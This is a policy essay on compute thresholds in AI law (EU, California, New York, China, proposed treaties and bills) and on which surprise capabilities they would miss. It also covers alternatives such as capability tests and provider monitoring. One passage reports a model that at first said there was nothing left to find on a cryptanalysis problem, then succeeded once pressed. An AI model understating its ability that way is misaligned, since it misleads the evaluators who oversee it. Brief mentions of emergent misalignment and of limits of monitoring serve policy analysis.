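The EU's AI Act sets duties for all general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks well, and heavier duties for the most capable ones. As a guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with less compute still counts if it does a wide enough range of tasks well, and one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does not count if it can only play chess, transcribe speech or forecast the weather.

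The duties fall on whoever puts the model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and don't make money from it are exempt from the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

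The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means models as capable as the most advanced ones. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce Europe-wide risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-source developers are not exempt from these duties.

The law presumes that a model has this level of capability once its training compute passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is less capable than the law presumes. If the Commission disagrees, the heavier duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

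The EU's compute total includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning, which is further training for particular purposes. Published estimates usually cover only the main run, so a model with a published figure slightly below 10²⁵ may still exceed the legal threshold.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) but did not change the threshold. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, still gives 10²⁵. The article also requires the Commission to adjust the number when better methods or hardware make it out of date.

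It is unclear whether the compute threshold should rise or fall, because one number can't track both a fixed level of danger and the most advanced models. Better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But the law is meant to single out the most advanced models, and those now use far more than 10²⁵ operations in training, which is a reason to raise it.

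### How the Commission can reach a smaller model

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a copy of the relevant annex from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria for this decision, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The other criteria include the model's test results, how independently it can act, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

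The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* describes a panel of 60 independent experts. Under the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and a contact at the company that provides the model, so the experts need to know that the model exists and who made it.

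A developer may also have to notify the European Commission about a model below the compute threshold. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires notification when a model has "high impact capabilities", and training compute is only one way to establish that. Read literally, this covers a developer that finds that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches the best models. But the Commission's guidance describes the duty to notify only in terms of compute, so a small developer could easily conclude that it has nothing to report.

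These powers apply only to general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot use them on a program that does one dangerous thing very well. The Act's definition also excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market. A company that keeps a model to itself can still come under the rules if it relies on the model to provide a service to others, but a team that is only experimenting usually does not.

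A company with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as systemic risks, leaving out trade secrets.

### When someone modifies a model

Small teams usually start with someone else's model, so the rule for modifications affects them more than the main thresholds do. In the Commission's view, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

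A third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The server with eight H100s would need almost 130 years to perform them. The late stage of training for Tülu 405B, which researchers built on Llama 3.1 405B, used about 1/25,000 of that amount.

Some modifiers can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines set fixed thresholds for these cases. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists them as a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. One server would reach the lower threshold in four months and the higher one in 33 years.

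A team that passes the limit with an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and any new training data. If the original model is a systemic risk, the team takes on all the heavier duties, including notifying the Commission. The Commission set the limit high so that businesses could adapt models without hiring lawyers, and it expects modifiers to cross the limit only in exceptional cases.

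### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through outside experts, and make a company restrict or withdraw a model. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with almost no income could in theory be fined that much. This is unlikely because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

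### California and New York

California's legislature first passed a compute threshold in 2024, in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Under the bill, anyone who used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model would have been responsible for the result as a new covered model.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. These "frontier developers" must publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

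Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Only these large developers face its fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

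No California official can extend SB 53 to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The law is unclear about people who build on someone else's model. It counts compute from the original training run and from any modification "the developer applies", so a court might have to decide whether lightly modifying a frontier model makes someone a frontier developer.

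The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final one. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as models trained to imitate a frontier model, if that training cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December in return for amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

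The amended act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding California's or New York's laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

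### The lower line for biology

The 2023 executive order used the same general threshold, 10²⁶, but required reporting from 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins.

The lower threshold, for biological models, reflected a judgment that a specialized model could be dangerous well before it was large. In 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, trained a protein-design model called ESM3 with about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

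Companies above either threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report them too. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. No American law has since replaced the biological threshold, including in California and New York.

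Britain has no compute threshold in law. *Beyond Training* describes an emerging voluntary code there with comparable benchmarks.

### China's different trigger

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, do not mention compute. They apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

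China's rules explicitly exclude organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a three-person company with a popular chatbot can face more requirements than a huge laboratory that never releases its model. Much of the required testing concerns political content and other material that China prohibits, but it also covers issues such as discrimination and privacy. The rules cover small developers that a compute threshold would exempt, but only once they have something to launch.

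### Proposals to go further

The most detailed proposal for lower thresholds is a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring from 10²². *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) outlines the plan, under which governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. People could still use existing models.

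The draft sets the limit for unmonitored chips at the equivalent of 16 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. They would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days but would take five years to reach the banned level. The chip limit makes it hard to break the ban in secret, at least on a single site, but still allows a small team to do plenty of experiments.

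Better methods would gradually make it possible to train dangerous models with less compute than these thresholds, so the treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or more efficient. Barnett expects that governments would otherwise have to keep lowering the thresholds. He thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single home graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The research restrictions are the hardest part of the plan to enforce, since research can consist of a few people thinking and running small tests. No government has adopted the proposal.

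In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

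The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and its definition of the term has changed. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Stan describes the later text as covering systems that outperform people in most of those tasks. Both versions include AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

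For small teams, the most important part is a separate ban on systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, regardless of training compute. The traits include the ability to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, to deceive people, and to automate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

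The main objection to that list is its breadth. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill's sponsors say current models can already hack into computers and automate AI research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. That is true of simpler systems but hard to reconcile with such a broad list. The article also notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A team that ignored signs of a dangerous ability in its own model might be guilty, though a team that did not know about the ability probably would not be.

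The bill has not become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and someone would have to introduce it again. Casar now wants to start with a "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support that bill.

### How many models are above each line?

Nobody knows exactly how many models exceed each threshold, because companies rarely publish their training compute. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from about a dozen developers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the lower European threshold of 10²³ FLOP around the same time, and another 126 that might be above it.

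Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. If the number grows at a steady percentage rate from 30 in mid-2025 to either end of that range, the total for December 2026 is:

30 × (103 ÷ 30)^(1.5 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 51

30 × (306 ÷ 30)^(1.5 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 81

There are probably between 50 and 80 such models now. The same forecast predicted 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. Only two or three models, including xAI's Grok 3, had plausibly passed that line by mid-2025, and the same calculation gives about 8 to 16 today. These figures are rough. They could be too low because spending on AI has grown quickly since the forecast, and they also depend on whether several products built from the same training run count as one model or many.

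The number of developers is smaller and even less certain. A reasonable guess is that 12 to 20 have trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and perhaps five or six above 10²⁶. Everyone in the second group probably earns more than $500 million a year, counting affiliates. If so, California's lighter duties for frontier developers below that revenue line currently apply to almost nobody.

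## Which surprises would a compute threshold miss?

Today's European and American compute thresholds would not have required the discoverers in any of the nine AI cases described earlier to notify anyone. Mirendil used the most training compute, no more than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's strictest duties begin.

Missing AlexNet doesn't make the thresholds a failure, because AlexNet wasn't dangerous. Applying the rules of 2026 to older cases is also a little unfair, since a threshold written in 2020 would have been much lower. The important question is whether officials would hear about a dangerous discovery made in the same way. A small team might train a cheap model from scratch, build a narrow model for biology, modify an open-weight model, or find a new use for an existing model. It might also use better methods to reproduce an old capability cheaply. Depending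 on the route, the law may apply to the discoverer, only to the upstream developer, or to nobody.

### A cheap model trained from scratch

AlexNet, the first deepfakes and the Tiny Recursive Model all used far less compute than the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations. Each also did one narrow job, so the European Commission could not have used its power to designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Nobody would have notified officials, and the public learned about deepfakes from a journalist.

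Mirendil-Base is much larger and probably passed 10²³. If it counts as general-purpose and Mirendil offers it in the EU, the company must keep documentation and publish a summary of the training data. It does not have to test the model for dangerous abilities or tell the Commission that the model exists. An official who found the summary would learn what data the model was trained on, but not what it could do. The laws in California and New York apply only from 10²⁶, at least twelve times the compute Mirendil could have used.

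### A narrow biological model

Dangerous abilities may need much less compute in biology than in general-purpose AI. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that specialized biological tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose models. At Heim's rate of $1.80 an hour per H100, reaching the 2023 executive order's biological threshold of 10²³ operations would cost about $126,000, which a well-funded university group could afford.

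Even that threshold was hard to set well. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointed out that one protein model had already exceeded it sixfold and that many others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker saw no sign that these models were more dangerous than earlier ones, and thought the threshold might be too low.

It is hard to know whether that judgment was right, because few people had checked. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) found no published independent biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. The few published studies had mostly tested general language models. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, had made only a voluntary promise to look for safety problems before releasing their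 work.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether biology should have a compute threshold. A low threshold would cover many research groups. For specialized tools, data quality also seems to matter more than the amount of computation, and researchers have not established scaling laws like those for language models. Pannu and colleagues would rather have developers test what a model enables people to do, starting with anything that could lead to a pandemic. They also advise against basing the tests on a list of known pathogens, which would miss new dangers. The American list of dangerous agents had this weakness when it left out mousepox.

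Since the executive order was revoked, no American compute threshold has applied specifically to biological models. In the EU, a model that only designs proteins is not general-purpose, and the AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research. If a small team found something dangerous in such a model today, neither the EU's compute thresholds nor those of the two states would require anyone to report it. Nor would they require a report about the drug-discovery software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules.

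### A changed open-weight model

Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a general-purpose model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Few come close to that threshold. Heim and Koessler found that later training usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run. The highest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model whose later training took twice as much compute as the original training. These figures are from 2024, before reasoning models made later training more important.

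A little extra training can still make a large difference. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵. The EU's upper threshold lies within that range.

What officials would learn therefore depends mostly on the model a team builds on. OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-4o, but it is very probably above the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the heavier duties would apply to the company. The team that discovered emergent misalignment could train GPT-4o further only through OpenAI's own service, which gave the company a chance to notice. By contrast, the s1 team downloaded Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, below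 the upper threshold. Alibaba cannot see what people do with their copies.

Heim and Koessler would not count the compute used to modify a model. Many people modify the same model, often repeatedly, and measuring every version would burden them for little benefit. Heim and Koessler would instead have the original developer try such modifications when testing the model, and repeat the tests from time to time. This could reveal a danger in advance if the developer thinks of the right modification, but most of the researchers whom the emergent misalignment team consulted did not foresee the team's result.

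### A new use for an existing model

A threshold for training compute cannot apply to people who find new uses for a model, because they do no training. Examples include the players who got GPT-3 to reason step by step, Peter Steinberger with OpenClaw, and Eric Lu, who factored RSA-260 with help from AI agents.

The law may still apply to the company that trained the model. If the model is above the threshold, the company must report serious incidents, but a surprising new ability is not an incident until something goes wrong. Nobody had anything to report when Steinberger's agent found a password and used it to transcribe a voice message. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the EU's upper threshold, so the heavier duties would not apply to a similar discovery in a model of that size today.

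Inference compute makes the problem worse. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that people could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it by using far more compute to run it. Lawmakers could count inference compute too, but then a model's legal status would depend on how each person used it. However, someone who gave a model like GPT-4 a hundred thousand times its usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it well without much more research. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference may need large groups of chips, which governments can monitor more easily than a single server.

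The table shows whom today's compute-based laws would reach in each situation.

| Kind of surprise | Earlier cases | Whom the rules reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, narrow model trained from scratch | AlexNet, deepfakes, Tiny Recursive Model | Nobody |
| Cheap general-purpose model trained from scratch | Mirendil-Base, if it qualifies | The discoverer, but only in the EU and with light duties |
| Narrow biological model | None of the nine | Nobody |
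| Changed model | Emergent misalignment, s1 | Usually only the upstream developer, with heavier duties if its model is large enough |
| New use | Step-by-step reasoning, OpenClaw, RSA-260 | Only the upstream developer, with heavier duties if its model is large enough |
| Capability that becomes cheaper | GPT-2's performance, now available for about $1,000 | The first developer if its model is large enough, but eventually not those who follow |

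### A capability that becomes cheaper

Even a capability that first appears above every threshold will not stay there. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods divide that requirement by g every year. The time until it takes only C operations is:

**years = log(10²⁶ ÷ C) ÷ log(g)**

| Training compute needed | Falling threefold a year | Tenfold | Sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (the EU's upper threshold) | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
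| 10²³ (the EU's lower threshold) | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 8.2 × 10²¹ (eight H100s for a month) | 8.6 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |

The range from 3 to 60 comes from Barnett's survey of earlier estimates. The low end is from a 2024 study that looked only at the main training run of models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives similar estimates, including one from Anthropic's chief executive.

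The high end is from MIRI, which also counted later training. Its figure of 60 is an average weighted toward some capability levels, based on the author's judgment. The median in the same data was 16. Critics objected that a few inefficient models inflated the result, but a reply in the online discussion noted that the requirement still fell 16- to 26-fold a year at capability levels without those models. The author expected about 20-fold over the following year, but thought anything from 2 to 200 was plausible.

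Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a rough best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Most estimates come from fitting a line to a handful of models, many with uncertain training compute, and one such line implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Developers may also tune their models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them, which would make progress look faster than it is.

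The bottom row of the table is the least certain. Some of the most important methods work much better at large scale, so compute requirements may fall more slowly as they approach what a single server can do. If requirements halved each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, a capability would take 13.6 years to come within reach of the eight chips. Its compute requirement would still fall below the EU's upper threshold in 3.3 years.

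Cheaper hardware would shorten the wait. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that rate holds, someone with $10,000, about the cost of a month on eight H100s, would have to wait about 6.6 years instead of 8.6 in the slowest case, and 2.1 instead of 2.3 in the fastest.

The interval is useful only if someone notices the capability at the start. Google's paper on step-by-step reasoning came 20 months after the GPT-3 paper. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 6-fold at the slowest rate in the table and 46-fold at the middle rate. If a major lab overlooked a dangerous ability for that long, smaller developers might be close to having it by the time anyone prepared.

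### When consumer computers passed the export limits

In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep fast computers away from foreign weapons programmes. It rated machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export those above a limit. From 1996, the limit for about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers.

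Personal computers soon caught up. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) listed two chips, one from Motorola and one from AMD, that each exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. The Motorola chip was in Apple's new Power Mac G4, a consumer desktop. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes how Apple used the restriction to advertise the computer.

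The government raised the limit for military buyers to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000. GAO reported a new limit of 28,000 that August, and by February 2001 it was 85,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. That was more than forty times the limit about fourteen months earlier. The outgoing Clinton administration said it would prefer to remove most controls on computer hardware. In December 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* announced that another control level in the export rules would go from 28,000 to 190,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, several times the limit once set for foreign military buyers.

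In a 1999 report to Congress, President Clinton justified the new limits by arguing that these computers were "so widely available that they are uncontrollable", not that they were harmless. The report found that computers of every speed had important military uses, so there was no safe level to choose. GAO complained that the report did not assess how these uses might affect American national security, which the law required, and that it exaggerated how many of the computers came from foreign manufacturers.

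The limits had also created a lot of paperwork for few serious cases. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved exports of 4,092 fast computers to these countries, but only 141 needed a licence. Exporters had to notify the government about the others and wait to see whether any agency objected.

Computing speed was a poor guide to danger. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) note in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. A fast computer cannot simulate a nuclear explosion well without data from real tests, which few countries have. The computer industry complained that MTOPS no longer reflected how modern machines worked, and an international group that coordinates export controls eventually replaced it with another measure.

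In one respect, a training compute threshold is sturdier than the old export limits, which better hardware alone made obsolete. Faster chips let more developers afford 10²⁵ operations, but they don't make a model trained with that many operations more dangerous. A compute threshold becomes a worse guide to danger mainly because training methods improve. But those methods have been improving faster than hardware, and regulators face much the same choice as they did with export limits. They can raise the threshold because too many companies have crossed it, even if the models are no safer than before.

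### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because more compute does not always make a model more capable, and more capable models are not always riskier. They argue that it is still good enough for a first filter, as long as regulators then test the models above the threshold to decide which precautions to require. The EU uses a similar threshold for online platforms, which face stricter rules once they have 45 million monthly users.

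Other measures are more closely related to danger but harder to use. Capability test results can change with the wording of a question, and a test can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter, developers would have to test every new model, which could ruin start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models very unlikely to be dangerous.

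The defence also relies on large developers usually reaching dangerous capabilities first. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and would leave those risks partly to other laws. They expect compute to gradually become a worse guide to risk, which would give regulators time to adjust.

Hooker argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that nobody has properly justified a threshold of either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Hooker also cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score for a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

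The trend continued after Hooker wrote. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size a model needed to reach one middling score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that developers may have tuned some of these models to do well on the tests.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they measure parameter counts, not training compute. A small model can take more compute to train than a large one if it trains on enough text, as the Commission's examples show. A tenfold drop in size could therefore mean a much smaller drop in training compute. The comparisons are more worrying for inference, because a smaller model is cheaper to run and more people have a computer that can run it.

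In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball contrasts compute thresholds with the many bank rules that depend on size. Banks generally want to grow, but compute is an expense, so AI companies want to get the same result with less of it, whatever the law says. Ball thinks this leaves regulators with two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold to match the largest models, it will cover only a few companies that already test their models, while others reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Kumar and Manning forecast the second outcome for fixed thresholds, with median estimates of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028.

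Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to each year's models, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A moving threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would not help with Ball's first problem, because a capability that was dangerous last year would still be dangerous after the threshold had moved above the models that have it.

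Some critics think the whole debate is about the wrong harms. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes a simple program, requiring very little computation, that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It discriminated against minorities and poor families, and the consequences included unjust debts, separated families and suicides. Heim and Koessler agree that rules about how people use AI should deal with such cases, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses. The Dutch case did not involve a new capability, so it supports having other laws more than it counts against using compute to look for surprises.

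### Which surprises the defence covers

Compute thresholds work best for general abilities that appear first in the largest models and that testers already know to look for. For example, a new model might be far better at hacking than its developer expected. A compute threshold can ensure that someone tests for this, assesses the risk and tells officials, though in California and New York these duties depend partly on the company's revenue.

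A compute threshold works less well for an ability that nobody has imagined. Transformer defends thresholds as a way to catch "anticipated" risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI had tested GPT-3's arithmetic without discovering how much better the model could do. A threshold would have drawn attention to GPT-3 only if regulators had set it low enough, and even then the company might have run the same tests and reported the same disappointing scores.

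For changed models and new uses, the defence covers the upstream developer at best. That could be enough when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can watch for unusual activity, but the defence is much weaker once people have downloaded the model. When a capability comes to need less compute over time, a threshold can provide a warning while only large developers have it. By the estimates above, the compute needed would fall below the EU's upper threshold in roughly seven months to two years.

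The defence does not cover cheap, narrow models. Heim and Koessler argue that other laws should deal with them, which is reasonable where such laws exist. For a biological model in a small laboratory, the only American reporting rule designed for such models ended in January 2025. By then, only a few models had ever been large enough for the rule to apply.

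## What else could detect or contain a surprise?

Lawmakers could decide which models trigger safety rules by looking at what a model can do, or at what people have already done with it, instead of counting the operations used to train it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers both approaches promising but warns of practical problems. It also advises lawmakers to be ready to adjust thresholds and to replace a measure that stops working.

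### Tested abilities and observed harm

Under a capability trigger, developers run a set of tests on a model and take on extra duties if it scores above a given level, however little compute was used to train it. Such a rule could have covered Mirendil-Base, which was below the EU's upper compute threshold, if the model had scored high enough on one of the tests. It might also have covered the software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, but only if someone had included that use in the tests, and the company that owned the software had never thought of it.

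A poor score may also reflect a flawed test rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an effort to improve the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, at first made no serious attempt and answered that there was nothing left to find. A researcher told it that models give up on such problems too easily and kept pressing it to look for something new. In about a week it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, though the full cipher is still safe. A tester who had accepted the first answer would have recorded the model as incapable, much as OpenAI's tests had understated GPT-3's ability at arithmetic.

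That result cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees, about a hundred times what Hugo Vergnes paid to train his language model. Small developers can afford to run a standard list of questions, but not to search this hard for every potentially worrying ability.

The other trigger is observed impact, such as the number of users or reported injuries. Officials could have acted on deepfakes when the first news story appeared in December 2017, and on OpenClaw within days of it suddenly becoming popular. Collecting reports of harm is fairly cheap, and *The California Report* points out that existing agencies could act on many of them without new powers. The objection is that somebody has to be harmed first. That may be tolerable for a malicious add-on, but if the surprise is a contagious virus, the first report could come too late.

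### Rules for whole companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. The rules would apply to a company once its size, measured for example by yearly spending on AI research and development, passed a threshold. They could cover the company's security, internal experiments and unreleased models.

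This would have been useful in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. A duty that begins when a model goes on sale would have come too late. The cost would also fall on companies that can easily afford it.

But the proposal leaves out small teams by design. Of the nine AI cases, only the Tiny Recursive Model came from a company that might have been big enough to be covered, Samsung, and that model only solves puzzles. Mirendil could qualify one day, but it trained its first model with less than $10 million of computing. Company rules can affect a small team only indirectly, by requiring the large companies that supply its models to notice what it does with them.

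### Monitoring by the companies that supply models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can scan requests automatically, have employees investigate suspicious accounts, and close them. In September 2025, Anthropic detected in this way a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state.

The players who taught GPT-3 to reason step by step sent all their text through OpenAI's servers, so the company could in principle have discovered the technique as soon as they did. But the traffic looked like people playing a game. Monitoring works better for dangers that somebody has already described. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in their joint statement of December 5 that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

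Even for known dangers, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a company receives a billion requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous. Its filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand:

real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms: about 10⁹ × 0.001 = 1,000,000

Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. The company can put flagged requests through a slower, more careful check, but each extra check also lets some dangerous requests through. Customers lose some privacy, and the model refuses to help honest researchers, because a cryptographer looking for a flaw to repair sends much the same requests as a thief.

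None of this works once people have downloaded a model. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so a copy fits on a portable drive. He adds that a government could probably never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had.

### Government tests of open-weight models

Governments can download an open-weight model like anyone else. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing office, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, the oldest of which had been public for eight months. Publishing the results could warn prospective users, but nobody could recall the models.

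Testers could learn more by changing a model before testing it, as a small team would. The s1 team got Qwen to do much better at mathematics with 26 minutes of extra training, and a government laboratory could have tried the same for less than $50. A laboratory that routinely tried a few dozen such changes on each important release would have a fair chance of finding abilities of this kind first. It would be much less likely to find something as unexpected as emergent misalignment.

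A testing office would also have to choose among thousands of open models, perhaps by number of downloads. Testing before release would do more good, but it would require the developer's cooperation, and many of the leading developers are Chinese companies with little reason to send unreleased models to an American agency.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists have an advantage here because someone who designs a dangerous organism on a computer still has to obtain the DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2024 the US government set out to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in his May 2025 order on biological research, President Trump told officials to revise those rules.

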